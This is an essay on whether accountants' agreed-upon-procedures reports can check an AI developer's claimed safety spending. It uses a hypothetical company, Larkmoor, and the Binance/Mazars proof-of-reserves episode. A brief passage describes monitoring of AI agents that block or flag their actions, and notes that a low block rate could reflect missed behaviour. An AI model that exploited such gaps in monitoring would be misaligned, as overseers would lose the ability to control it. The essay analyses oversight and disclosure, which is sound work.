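The IAASB notes that if the practitioner has to drop the expert's procedures, the client can hire the expert separately. That may be more honest for Larkmoor. The accountant would report on the money and the tags, and a machine-learning researcher would publish a signed opinion on the projects.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a minimum share of compute for safety. Auditors would enforce publication of all code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to separate safety progress from capabilities progress. A company would have little reason to do valuable commercial work under the safety label, because its competitors could copy the results. An accountant could check publication by following the web address on the form for each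 of the 40 projects and reporting whether the code is there. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as methods for getting past a model's safeguards. A developer could stretch the exceptions to cover much more than this, though the accountant could easily count how many it claimed.

### How procedures become weaker

Larkmoor could remove the one exception from its report with small changes to the procedures, without hiding a record or lying.

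| Weaker version | Finding from the same records |
|---|---|
| Agree the $240 million in the safety report to the $240 million in the finance team's schedule. | The amounts agree. |
| Report a difference in computing costs only if it exceeds $5 million. | There is no difference of more than $5 million. |
| List tag changes made during 2026. | Staff changed the tags of 393 jobs. |
| Confirm that Larkmoor has a written classification rule. | Larkmoor has a written classification rule. |
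| Trace 60 payroll records that Larkmoor selects. | All 60 records agree. |

The first version could reveal only a copying error, because the finance team typed $240 million into the schedule and then copied it into the safety report. Readers of the finished report could easily miss this, because "we agreed the amount to the supporting schedule" sounds like a check against evidence. The remedy is to compare the amount with records kept for some other purpose, such as the computing log that engineers use to run their jobs or the bank's payment records. The practitioner also watches the export of the log, because a file that the finance team had prepared in advance could be another copy of the schedule.

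A $5 million threshold would remove the $3 million difference from the report, though many people would find it reasonable because it is only about 2% of the computing costs. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the engaging party sets any threshold under the American AT-C 215, so Larkmoor could choose the number itself. Under AT 201, a practitioner reports all findings unless the specified parties have agreed on a limit, and any limit must appear in the report. Larkmoor's practitioner should ask the company to justify the threshold before anyone has seen the log, because it is much easier to choose a threshold well when nobody knows which differences it will exclude.

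If the list of tag changes stopped at the end of 2026, it would leave out the 19 jobs from January. The report would then contain no evidence for or against the finance director's explanation. This could happen by accident, because "during the year" is the natural phrase to use in an annual report.

Some weak procedures have the practitioner read a document instead of checking the figures. Larkmoor might ask the practitioner to read its note on methods and report that the note describes how the company calculates safety spending. Under the PCAOB's AT 201, merely reading an assertion, or information about the subject, is not a sufficient procedure. ISRS 4400 (Revised) has no equivalent sentence, so a practitioner working under that standard would have to object that reading the note did not suit the purpose. AT 201 also bars a practitioner from reading the internal auditors' report just to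 repeat their findings. The practitioner may repeat the internal auditors' checks, which would be a sensible way to save effort if Larkmoor's own auditors had already tested the tags.

The practitioner has limited duties to resist all this once the engagement has begun. Under AT 201, a practitioner need not work out how the agreed procedures differ from those an examination would have needed. The practitioner has a stronger duty to include in the report anything they happen to learn that significantly contradicts its subject, even if no procedure covered it. Suppose Larkmoor had commissioned only the spreadsheet comparison, and an engineer mentioned that half the safety tags were wrong. An AT 201 practitioner who had good reason to believe this could not report only that the amounts agree. The IAASB leaves more to judgement, and expects the practitioner to decide how to respond to anything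 that suggests the information may be misleading.

SSAE No. 19 allows the parties to develop procedures during the engagement, according to the AICPA's (2023) summary. The Journal of Accountancy explains that the client can wait until the letter it signs at the end of the work to acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate. This helps when nobody knows at the start what the records contain. For example, Larkmoor's first export might show that the log had no change history before March, and the parties would have to rewrite the procedure. But a client that signs at the end may already know which procedures produced exceptions.

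Larkmoor could deal with this by publishing the ten procedures before the practitioner opened the log. An easier option is to print the date on which the parties agreed each procedure, along with any later change and the reason for it. The IAASB allows a practitioner to refer to the date of agreement, and one of its specimen reports does so. A reader who saw that the parties had raised a threshold from $0.5 million to $5 million two days after the export could ask whether the exported data had prompted the change.

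## What the findings would and would not establish

In its annual safety report, Larkmoor states that it spent $480 million, or 8% of its R&D budget, on safety. This statement combines several claims, and the accountant's findings support some of them much better than others. A reader who learns that the accountant ran ten checks and found one exception, worth $3 million, might well conclude that the whole statement is true.

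| Claim | Relevant procedures | What the findings support |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | 3, 7, 9, 10 | Yes, after a $3.0m correction |
| The amounts exist in Larkmoor's records | 1, 3, 7, 8, 9 | Yes, though most of them are allocations |
| Staff followed the written rule | 5, 6, 7, 9 | Largely, except for security |
| The rule was stable | 2, 4 | No, it changed in November |
| Larkmoor left nothing out | 1, 6 | Partly |
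| The work served safety | 5 | Only that staff labelled it that way |
| The spending was additional | None | Nothing |
| The amount was adequate | None | Nothing |

### Sums and records

Anyone can divide $480 million by $6,000 million, so the practitioner adds little by checking that calculation. Checking the additions behind the figures is more useful, because it requires access to the payroll and the computing log. The PCAOB's AT 201 is a fair guide to how risk is divided between the practitioner and the report's users, although it does not govern Larkmoor's report. Under AT 201, the practitioner bears the risk of carrying out a procedure wrongly or misreporting the result, while users bear the risk of misunderstanding the findings or of the procedures being insufficient for their needs.

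After the correction, the practitioner found $477.0 million in Larkmoor's records. Only a third of that, the $160 million for pay and security, went directly to staff and suppliers as safety costs. The other $317 million comes from allocations. Larkmoor paid for chips and electricity, but no supplier billed it $237 million for safety computing. That figure depends on the staff's tags and an internal hourly rate, and the $80 million for post-training depends on the 20% that Larkmoor chose.

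The denominator is the best-supported part of the claim because it comes from audited accounts. The auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole, not each line separately, but R&D is probably Larkmoor's largest cost, so an auditor would be unlikely to miss a serious error in it.

### What 60 clean payroll records imply

The practitioner traced 60 randomly selected payroll records out of 1,800 and found nothing wrong. A reader would naturally like to know about the other 1,740. If a proportion p of all the records are wrong, each random pick has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that all 60 are right is (1 − p)^60. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

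(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The reader may therefore infer, at 95% confidence, that at most about 4.9% of the records are wrong, or a little under 90 of them. "95% confidence" means that if the error rate were any higher, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors less than one time in 20. This differs from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 4.9%, which the reader could calculate only with some prior view of how careful Larkmoor's payroll department is. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which here gives 5%, so halving the limit takes about twice as many records.

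The limit applies to records rather than money, and a few wrong records could include very large bonuses. If the wrong records were of average size, 4.9% of the $90 million payroll would be $4.4 million, or 0.07% of R&D spending, so sampling error in the payroll would hardly change the 8%.

The practitioner may not draw this inference in the report. The IAASB does not count conclusions as findings, and "no more than 4.9% of the payroll records are wrong" is a conclusion about 1,740 records that the practitioner did not open. AT 201 allows sampling as a procedure once the parties have agreed on its parameters, but the practitioner can report only how many records they chose, how they chose them and what they found.

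The distinction matters even when the missing step is only two lines of algebra. A practitioner who gave assurance on the payroll would also have looked at how Larkmoor adds people to it and compared the results with other evidence. A reader who takes the missing step alone has to decide whether the assumptions behind it hold.

The calculation does not hold for a hand-picked sample. Suppose a third of the payroll records were wrong and Larkmoor handed over 60 that it had already checked and found correct. The sample would be clean every time, so the result would be no evidence about the rest. The calculation can also fail when nobody is trying to hide errors. The practitioner inspected the 25 largest security invoices, and large invoices often go through stricter approval than small ones, so a clean result doesn't imply a low error rate among the small invoices.

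A reader can still put a cruder limit on errors in the security costs. The 25 invoices cover $44.0 million of the $70.0 million, so even if every other security cost were wrong, the claim would fall by at most $26.0 million, or about 0.4 percentage points. The projects can be limited in the same way. The practitioner read the approval forms of 40 projects, which used 68.0 million of the 98.75 million chip-hours. If all 120 unread forms broke the rule, Larkmoor's claim would fall by 30.75 million chip-hours, worth $73.8 million, and its safety share would drop from 7.95% to 6.7%. That is very unlikely, because 30 of the 40 forms were selected at random from the 150 smaller projects and none of them failed. From this, a reader can infer at 95% confidence that no more than 12 of the 150 fail.

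All these limits depend on what counts as an error under the procedure. A payroll record passes if the employee belonged to a listed team and received the money, whatever they worked on that month.

### Whether staff followed the rule, and whether it stayed the same

The evidence that staff followed the rule is fairly good for the research projects but weaker for individual jobs, because the approval forms describe projects while the tags belong to jobs. An engineer could run a commercial experiment under a safety project's code, and both the tag and the form would look right. There is no evidence that staff followed the rule's section on security costs, because the practitioner compared the invoices only with the year and the cost centre. Larkmoor could get this evidence by having the practitioner compare the same 25 invoices with that section.

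The rule changed in November, so it was not stable. Readers don't know whether Larkmoor used a different rule in 2025, which they would need to know to compare the two years. Staff could also apply the rule differently over time without changing its wording. For example, they might gradually begin to file general work on factual accuracy under "detecting deception", and the version history would not show it.

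The list of tag changes is another way to judge stability. Staff moved 9.0 million chip-hours into safety and 1.5 million out of it, a net gain of 7.5 million. At $2.40 an hour, that is $18 million, or 0.3% of R&D spending. Many of the changes may be honest corrections, since people forget to tag jobs. A reader can check the appendix for patterns, such as many changes on one day, but would need to ask Larkmoor for the reasons.

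### Different percentages from the same records

Larkmoor could have adopted a quite different rule and still received a clean report. The table uses the amounts in Larkmoor's schedule, before the $3 million correction.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts, with the whole post-training pool | $800m | 13.3% |
| All four parts, as published | $480m | 8.0% |
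| Dedicated pay and tagged computing jobs | $330m | 5.5% |
| Dedicated pay and half of the tagged computing jobs | $210m | 3.5% |

Each row is defensible. Someone who counts the whole pool could argue that post-training is where a model learns what to refuse. Someone who uses the 5.5% figure could argue that security and post-training should be left out because any company selling a model would need both. The 3.5% figure would suit a reader who thinks half of the tagged work mainly makes Larkmoor's models more capable. A practitioner could check any of the four figures against the rule used to produce it and report no exceptions, because the procedures test whether Larkmoor followed its rule, not whether it chose a good one.

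Larkmoor could also raise its percentage without changing the rule, spending more money or doing more research. To reach 9%, staff could add the safety tag to 25 million chip-hours of jobs that had already run, which at $2.40 an hour come to $60 million. The safety total would rise to $540 million, and R&D spending would stay at $6,000 million because it already included those jobs.

The practitioner would find no exceptions in most of the procedures. The schedule would match the log, and the recalculation would give 9.00%. The approval forms would also pass if staff chose untagged jobs from the existing safety projects or edited the forms of other projects. Of the ten procedures, only the list of tag changes would show the extra $60 million.

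That list records only changes to a job's tag, so it would miss borderline jobs that staff tagged as safety from the start. It would also miss an ordinary project that Larkmoor closed in December and reopened in January with a new name and a new form. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work that survives this kind of reframing, and Larkmoor's rule clearly wouldn't. A practitioner could help by listing every project whose code, staff or datasets carried over from an untagged project the year before. Some would be legitimate changes of direction, but readers would at least see them.

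### Whether Larkmoor left anything out

ISRS 4400 (Revised) requires every report to state that additional procedures might have revealed other matters. For Larkmoor's claim, any such matters would most likely be in the computing log.

The practitioner searched 1,240 untagged projects for safety work and found none that met the rule. This is decent evidence that Larkmoor did not omit any safety projects, but few readers worry about such omissions, since they would make the claimed figure too low. Omissions from the denominator are more serious because they would make the figure too high. Dean and Larsen name external compute, meaning chips outside the company's own monitored supply, as one of the loopholes that worry them most.

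Measuring the claim in dollars gives some protection, because the bill for rented chips would normally appear in R&D spending even if their hours were missing from the log. But the missing hours would still inflate the hourly rate, and so the cost assigned to safety. Suppose Larkmoor rented chips for 250 million chip-hours of capabilities research and left them out of the log, while their cost stayed in the $4,200 million of R&D computing costs. The true total would be 2,000 million chip-hours, at a rate of $2.10. The safety-tagged jobs would cost $207 million instead of $237 million, and the safety share of spending would be about 7.5%. Those jobs' share of R&D compute would also fall, from 5.6% to 4.9%.

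None of the ten procedures would catch this oversight, because the practitioner recalculated the rate from the log itself. An extra procedure to compare the log with supplier contracts could catch such oversights.

### Whether the work served safety

The approval forms show only that staff described the 40 projects as safety work. This is weak evidence about the research itself, particularly if the staff knew that their employer would publish the total.

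If Larkmoor published the 30 project descriptions that Dean and Larsen recommend, readers could judge for themselves whether the projects were safety work. Because a project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute, the share of projects that a reader rejects estimates the share of compute that the reader would reject. If an outside researcher thought 6 of the 30 were capabilities work, the best estimate would be a fifth of Larkmoor's safety computing, or $47 million. With only 30 projects, the 95% range runs from about 8% to 39%, or $18 million to $91 million. This range covers only the uncertainty from sampling, not disagreement between researchers, and a different researcher might reject 15 of the 30.

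Even research that everyone accepts as safety work can fail, and spending records don't show which projects made a model safer. Measures of results come a little closer to showing that. Along with its compute share, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its AI agents. According to IT之家, one system checks what agents are about to do and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

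An accountant could count blocked actions as easily as chip-hours, but the count would be just as hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in are supposed to follow its metrics, verify its safety practices and report incidents. That seems a better way to learn whether the work is useful, though it depends on readers trusting the evaluators' judgement.

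### Whether the spending was additional or enough

Spending is additional if Larkmoor would not have spent the money anyway. A company whose model weights are worth billions would protect them from competitors whatever it thought about AI risk, and it would need post-training to make a product people want to use. Much of the $150 million for protecting weights and post-training might therefore have been spent anyway. No record shows what Larkmoor would have spent if nobody had asked about safety.

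A comparison with the previous year would help a little. If Larkmoor had spent $400 million of $4,000 million on safety in 2025, its safety spending in 2026 would have risen by $80 million but fallen from 10% to 8% of the total. The practitioner could report both changes as findings if Larkmoor recalculated the 2025 figures under the 2026 rule. The reader would still have to guess how much of the increase was ordinary growth.

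The effect of extra safety spending also depends on where the money comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, shifting compute to safety research from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, but shifting it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the world at each level of risk for longer.

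Larkmoor's percentage would be a poor guide to this choice. If Larkmoor moved $60 million of computing from capabilities research to safety research, its safety share would rise to 9.0%, the same result as if staff only changed the tags. If it took the $60 million from serving customers, which is not an R&D cost, R&D spending would rise to $6,060 million and the safety share would be 8.9%. Relabelling old work would therefore raise the published figure slightly more than moving computing from customers to new safety research.

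A reader needs a benchmark from outside the accounts to judge whether 8% is enough. The pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) proposes one in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capability, on which ptd gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. The 25% is based on nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The analogy is loose, because a reactor's capital costs and a company's compute are very different denominators, and ptd calls the proposed share "obviously, not enough". Larkmoor's 5.6% of R&D compute is well below 25%, but its records can't show whether 25% is the right target.

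In Gan's calibrated model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a plan that takes compute from customers and does more of the safety work early cuts it to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the plan cuts it to 14%. Nobody knows the real starting probability. Gan also finds that committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. Larkmoor's post-training might both improve safety and advance capabilities. An accountant can report how Larkmoor divides the cost of that work, but not how much the work speeds up the next model.

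### Are such findings worth having?

The best argument for these reports is that they make it hard to invent a number. If Larkmoor had published $240 million for computing jobs and the log supported only $120 million, the practitioner would have reported the difference. A practitioner who came across signs of fraud would also have to decide how to respond. According to the IAASB, law or ethical rules may require them to tell an outside authority, although a duty of confidentiality sometimes prevents this. Finance staff who know someone will recalculate the schedule will probably be more careful with it.

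The size of this effect is uncertain, particularly for a voluntary report with few penalties for misreporting, and the error rates in European research grants don't settle it. Outright invention may also be fairly rare. A developer that wants a bigger safety figure can more easily widen its rule for what counts as safety spending, and that doesn't involve lying to an accountant.

This makes disclosing the rule more valuable than checking the sums. With Larkmoor's report, a critic can see the November change to the rule, remove the parts they object to, and argue for 5.5%. With only the original sentence, the critic could do little more than express doubt. Larkmoor could give readers most of this benefit by publishing its rule and the four amounts without hiring anyone. The accountant adds evidence that staff used the published rule and that the document system held no other versions.

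AUP reports may also help regulators in the longer term. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI R&D short of switching off the chips would depend on verified records of how companies use their compute. A developer that commissions AUP reports has a reason to start keeping a log with a full change history now, and that log would be useful to a regulator later even if the regulator had no use for Larkmoor's definition of safety.

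The case against these reports is that they make an arbitrary category look exact. The practitioner's correction moved Larkmoor's share by 0.05 percentage points, from 8.00% to 7.95%. The four definitions above give shares from 3.5% to 13.3%, a spread almost 200 times as large, and the practitioner has no finding to report about it. The IAASB's own examples of non-financial subjects include passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority and greenhouse gas emissions reported to a regulator. In those cases, the body that receives the figure can decide what counts, whereas Larkmoor decides for itself what counts as safety spending.

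A checked percentage could also distort safety work. If outsiders judge Larkmoor by its safety share, managers have a reason to favor compute-heavy experiments over cheaper work, such as reading transcripts, that may be just as useful. Readers would also see only the reports that developers chose to publish. If ten developers commissioned reports and only the three with clean findings released them, the public would have an unrepresentative sample of developers, however carefully each practitioner had sampled the payroll records.

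These objections seem decisive against a report that supports only the headline percentage. They are weaker against one with the full breakdown, because readers can recalculate the share using their own definition of safety spending instead of Larkmoor's. The disagreement is partly about who will read the report. Researchers who redo the calculation will learn something, but people who see only that accountants checked the 8% may become too confident in it.

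Larkmoor could reduce that risk by having the practitioner calculate the share under several definitions, agreed before anyone opened the log, and report 3.5%, 5.5% and 8.0% side by side as ordinary findings. Few developers would volunteer for this, but a regulator or investor that helped choose the procedures could insist on it.

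## How readers mistake findings for assurance

In December 2022 an AUP report on Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, reached an unusually large audience, and many of the people who described it in public called it an audit. The accounting firm Mazars had checked the bitcoin Binance held. FTX, a rival exchange, had collapsed the month before amid allegations that it had made risky bets with customers' money, and customers of other exchanges were worried about their deposits. Several exchanges responded by hiring outside firms to produce "proof of reserves" reports, meant to show that an exchange still holds its customers' coins.

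### What Mazars reported

Binance hired Mazars' South African affiliate to perform agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400 (Revised). Binance acknowledged that the procedures were appropriate, but the intended readers were outsiders, as they would be for a public report on safety spending. The stated purpose of Mazars' *Proof of Reserve Report* (7 December 2022) was to offer customers and prospective customers "additional transparency and reassurance" that their assets were collateralized, existed on the blockchain and were under Binance's control. A blockchain is a public record of transactions, so anyone can see how many coins an address holds, but not who controls the address.

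"Reassurance" is an odd purpose for an engagement that gives no assurance. Most of the same procedures would have suited a more neutral purpose, such as helping customers compare Binance's records with the blockchain.

Mazars also gave "collateralized" its own definition, which Binance met if the assets covered by the engagement equalled or exceeded the net amount of those assets it owed to customers. In everyday lending, collateral is property the lender can seize if the borrower fails to pay, but Mazars' definition did not require Binance's customers to have any such right.

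The engagement covered bitcoin and two kinds of wrapped bitcoin (tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains). Mazars treated all three as interchangeable because Binance's customer records did not separate them. It checked seven types of customer account, only as they stood at 23:59:59 UTC on 22 November 2022. The engagement excluded all other coins and Binance's other debts.

In its disclaimers, Mazars wrote that it expressed no opinion or assurance conclusion, that it made no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that additional procedures might have revealed other matters. It also stated that no independence requirements applied.

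Some of the ten procedures were fairly demanding. Mazars looked up the balances on the blockchains itself and compared them with Binance's totals. For some addresses, it told Binance to move a specific amount at a specific time, which requires the private key, the secret code that controls an address. The evidence was weaker for certain "hot wallets", the addresses an exchange keeps online for everyday withdrawals. Mazars confirmed only that two websites had tagged these addresses as Binance's, and explained in a footnote that the websites add tags on request without considering who controls the private key. To check what Binance owed, Mazars inspected the code that extracted customers' balances, relying on management to explain the settings, and watched management run it.

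Mazars calculated two ratios from the same holdings of 582,486 bitcoin, and printed them as 97% and 101%.

| Measure of what Binance owed | Bitcoin owed | Difference from holdings | Holdings as a share of bitcoin owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deducting bitcoin lent to customers | 597,602 | 15,116 short | 97.5% |
| After deducting bitcoin lent to customers | 575,742 | 6,744 over | 101.2% |

The two ratios differ because Binance had lent 21,860 bitcoin to customers, who had pledged other coins in return. Deducting these loans turns a shortfall into a surplus, which is reasonable if the borrowers repay, or if Binance can sell the pledged coins for enough to replace the bitcoin. The tenth procedure should have helped readers judge this. Mazars was to obtain a list of the dollar values of the loans and the pledged coins, to ensure that the pledged coins were worth more in total. Mazars reported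 that it had obtained the list, but gave neither the values nor the result of the comparison. It did call the loans "over-collateralized" in the previous finding, but the footnotes there contain only a comment from Binance's management and a link to Binance's blog.

The threshold for reporting exceptions was also large compared with the surplus. Mazars would report a difference between Binance's records and the blockchain only if it exceeded 1%. One per cent of the holdings is about 5,800 bitcoin, so an unreported difference could have removed most of the 6,744-bitcoin surplus. There is no sign that this happened, but someone who saw only "101%" would not have known it could.

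Some of Mazars' wording in its Binance report sounded like assurance, which helped readers mistake the report for a verdict. In one procedure, Mazars was to "conclude whether" Binance's assets covered what it owed. In a finding, Mazars wrote "we ensured" that the code was designed to extract a complete and accurate list. Both phrases resemble terms that ISRS 4400 (Revised) warns practitioners about.

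### How the findings became an "audit"

Mazars claimed more in its announcement than in its report. The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) quotes the firm's website, where Mazars wrote that Binance controlled in-scope assets "in excess of 100% of their total platform liabilities". Most readers would take "total platform liabilities" to mean everything Binance owed its customers in any coin, but Mazars had looked only at bitcoin. The Block called the work an audit and wrote that Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. It later changed the article to clarify that the report covered only bitcoin.

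Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, tweeted, "Audited proof of reserves. Transparency", according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows 'Proof' It Has All Your Bitcoin*. The headline of Thomas (2022), *Binance Proof-of-Reserves Audit Shows Holdings Are Overcollateralized*, also wrongly called Mazars' work an audit, and the article told readers that Binance had enough assets for mass withdrawals. Mazars' report covered only one coin, so it could not support that claim, however well Mazars had done the work.

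Other outlets were more careful, but their headlines still had to be short. Kitco's *Binance users' Bitcoin accounts are 101% collateralized with BTC* (2022) quoted the main disclaimers at length. Forkast's *Some 97% of Binance's liabilities collateralized by Bitcoin, Wrapped Bitcoin* led with the lower ratio. Someone who read only these two headlines could have thought they were about different reports.

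Some of the mistakes made Binance look worse. Blockworks mistook what Binance owed after deducting loans, 575,742 bitcoin, for its assets, so it reported a shortfall of 21,860 bitcoin instead of 15,116. It also repeated the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of about $245 million, which matches the smaller shortfall at the prices of the time.

No AUP report contains an opinion, so the lack of one was not a sign of trouble at Binance. John Reed Stark, a former head of internet enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nevertheless called it a red flag that the report contained no opinion or assurance conclusion and did not address financial controls. Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the rival exchange Kraken, made a better point, that Binance seemed to be proving collateral instead of reserves. Customers who had deposited bitcoin wanted to know whether the bitcoin was there,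 and the 101% figure relied partly on borrowers' other coins. Binance replied that the ratio would have been 101% without the loans.

CryptoNewz's *Investors Not Satisfied with Binance's Proof-of-Reserves Audit* quotes Douglas Carmichael, a former chief auditor of the PCAOB, as saying that calling the work an audit was "a gross misrepresentation". An accounting professor went further and called the report "worthless", according to Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023). This seems too harsh, since Mazars had independently established that hundreds of thousands of coins existed and had gathered some evidence that Binance controlled them. But the findings were far too narrow to show whether Binance could pay everyone it owed.

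### Mazars stops, and regulators respond

On 16 December, nine days after the date on the report, Mazars paused its proof-of-reserves work for the whole cryptocurrency sector. *Mazars Pauses Work on Crypto Clients* (Steinhardt, 2022) quotes the firm as citing "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood by the public". In a press statement, which NPR (2022) also carried, the firm said the reports gave limited findings from agreed procedures at one moment in the past and were neither assurance nor an audit opinion.

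Mazars had a point about the public, but its announcement about "total platform liabilities" contributed to the confusion. As Blockworks' *As Crypto Auditors Call It Quits, What Will Take Their Place?* noted, the report also seems to have disappeared from the firm's website. If so, the page with the disclaimers became harder to find than the headlines.

Binance could not easily replace the firm. It said it had approached several large firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and that the Big Four were unwilling to do a proof of reserves for a private cryptocurrency company. An AI developer whose first AUP report caused similar confusion might also find other firms reluctant to produce the second.

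The correction had a limited effect on the press. The day before the pause, Fortune's *Audits could solve crypto's transparency problem* (2022) had put "audits" in quotation marks and warned that the documents did not give a full picture of assets and liabilities. But in February 2023, Fortune wrote that "the audit said" Binance's bitcoin reserves were overcollateralized.

It is less clear how many customers the report reassured. Steinhardt reports that customers withdrew $6 billion from Binance in the week before the pause, and Blockworks notes that users of the exchanges Crypto.com and OKX had withdrawn hundreds of millions of dollars despite similar reports. Binance was also under criminal investigation, which may have worried customers more than the report calmed them. The press coverage is good evidence that people misdescribed the findings, but much weaker evidence that readers trusted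 them too much.

On 8 March 2023, staff of the PCAOB's Office of the Investor Advocate warned in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and do not give investors "any meaningful assurance". An exchange might borrow the assets just before the check or lend them out just after it. The staff added that such reports probably do not address liabilities, although Mazars had compared Binance's bitcoin with the bitcoin the exchange owed its customers.

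For AUP reports in particular, the staff emphasised that the company's management chooses the procedures and that nobody represents them as sufficient. The PCAOB does not inspect any of this work, and it would not normally inspect a voluntary report on AI safety spending either.

The advisory's warning is sound but blunt. It applies to reports that offer reasonable assurance, limited assurance or none, because no uniform standards governed either kind of assurance for crypto reserves. A reader comparing two reports would learn to distrust both, but would get little help deciding which had better evidence.

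In July 2023 the SEC's chief accountant, Paul Munter, warned in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto "Assurance" Work* that an accounting firm could be liable for fraud if material misstatements about its work misled investors in securities. His staff thought that a firm whose client misdescribed its work should consider a "noisy withdrawal", publicly dissociating itself from the client, and should tell the SEC if that was not enough. The statement has no legal force and concerns cryptocurrency, but the fraud rules behind it are general, so a firm should take similar care if an AI developer that is selling shares calls an AUP report an audit.

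In 2025 the AICPA published reporting criteria for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The criteria cover how an issuer presents the number of tokens in circulation and the assets available to redeem them, so accountants have something to measure the issuer's statement against. They would not have applied to Binance's bitcoin, and they do little to help someone who misreads an AUP report. But they make assurance more practical, so issuers have less reason to rely on AUP reports. Equivalent criteria for AI safety spending would be harder to write because there is no counterpart to a stablecoin issuer's promise to redeem each token for a known amount.

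### Experiments on readers

Most experiments on what readers take from accountants' reports have used assurance reports, but one of them tested whether readers respond to the procedures, which matters a great deal for AUP reports. Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, asked people how confident they were in a company's greenhouse gas figures after reading an assurance report. They varied whether the report included or explicitly excluded a procedure essential for reasonable assurance, how the engagement was labeled, and whether the accountant's conclusion took the positive form or the negative "nothing came to our attention" form.

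Whether the essential procedure had been performed made no significant difference to readers' confidence, even when the report expressly said it had not. A positive conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each raised confidence. A working-paper version of the study, *Can Customized Procedure Descriptions Communicate Information Credibility?* (2018), criticised the IAASB for presuming that ordinary readers could judge reliability from descriptions of procedures. The IAASB itself maintains that expert practitioners cannot quantify the limited assurance they provide.

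The experiment could have missed a small effect, so a non-significant result does not prove that the procedure had no effect. The result is still bad news for AUP reports, because their readers have to judge the procedures for themselves. If ordinary readers respond like the participants, many would be just as confident in Larkmoor's 8% without the procedure that lists tag changes, the only one that could expose relabelling.

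Explicit comparisons may help more. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in one type of engagement with those in another. Participants read either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, with or without such sentences. Low and Boo also measured each participant's prior knowledge of assurance.

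Without the comparisons, participants could not tell the two levels of assurance apart. When only the limited assurance report included a comparison, as the rules of the time required, the better-informed participants could distinguish them but the others could not. When both reports included one, both groups could. This suggests that a disclaimer such as "This is not an assurance engagement" works better when readers also know what a stronger report would have involved.

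Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with 110 auditors averaging 8.7 years' experience. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had voluntarily reported its fresh water use, along with an accountant's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. Half of each group was told that the company wrote its report mainly for investors, and the other half that it wrote for a wider public, but this made no significant difference to participants' confidence.

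The participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how likely the water disclosure was to be accurate, how likely it was to be complete, and how sure they were that it was fairly stated. The researchers averaged the three answers.

| Participants | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students knew that limited assurance was weaker, but lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups were almost equally confident. The gap under limited assurance came mainly from the questions about accuracy and fair statement, where the students scored about 0.9 points higher. On completeness they scored only about 0.2 points higher, so they seem to have been nearly as alert as the auditors to possible omissions.

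This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. The test of whether the gap depends on the level of assurance gives a p-value of 0.042, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time if there were no real effect. But the test is one-sided, counting only results in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The auditors are also only a practical benchmark, because nobody knows how confident a reader ought to be.

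On the other hand, the experiment may understate the problem outside the laboratory, because participants got help that people who see a headline about a safety budget don't get. They had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue, and those who got them wrong received feedback and tried again.

Readers can also trust a report too little. Pillsbury's *Limited Assurance Engagements* found that bankers overestimated the assurance in reviews of interim accounts but underestimated it in reviews of financial forecasts. A reader might dismiss a useful AUP report because it contains no opinion, much as some critics dismissed Mazars' findings.

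Yardley (1986), *Lenders' and Accountants' Perceptions of the Information Risk Reduction*, comes closest to testing an AUP report. In this doctoral experiment, 17 bank loan officers and 23 accountants judged how much various sets of procedures reduced the risk that a company's accounts were wrong. The sets combined three levels of work on internal controls, two of detailed testing and two of analytical comparisons. Their judgements changed with the procedures, but the lenders and the accountants judged the procedures differently.

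Yardley's results are more encouraging than those of Vera-Muñoz and colleagues, perhaps because loan officers read accounts for a living. Yardley's participants also judged several sets of procedures, which makes the differences easier to notice, whereas someone reading about Larkmoor would normally see only one report. Yardley also asked about accounts that follow established rules, so the experiment can't show how readers handle a figure whose definition is in dispute.

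The results on labels and procedures therefore probably apply to members of the public who read an AUP report on safety spending. They apply less well to AI researchers or specialist journalists, who may know which checks matter. The finding on positive conclusions is harder to apply because an AUP report has no conclusion. Readers might be more cautious without one, or they might treat "no exceptions" as a conclusion.

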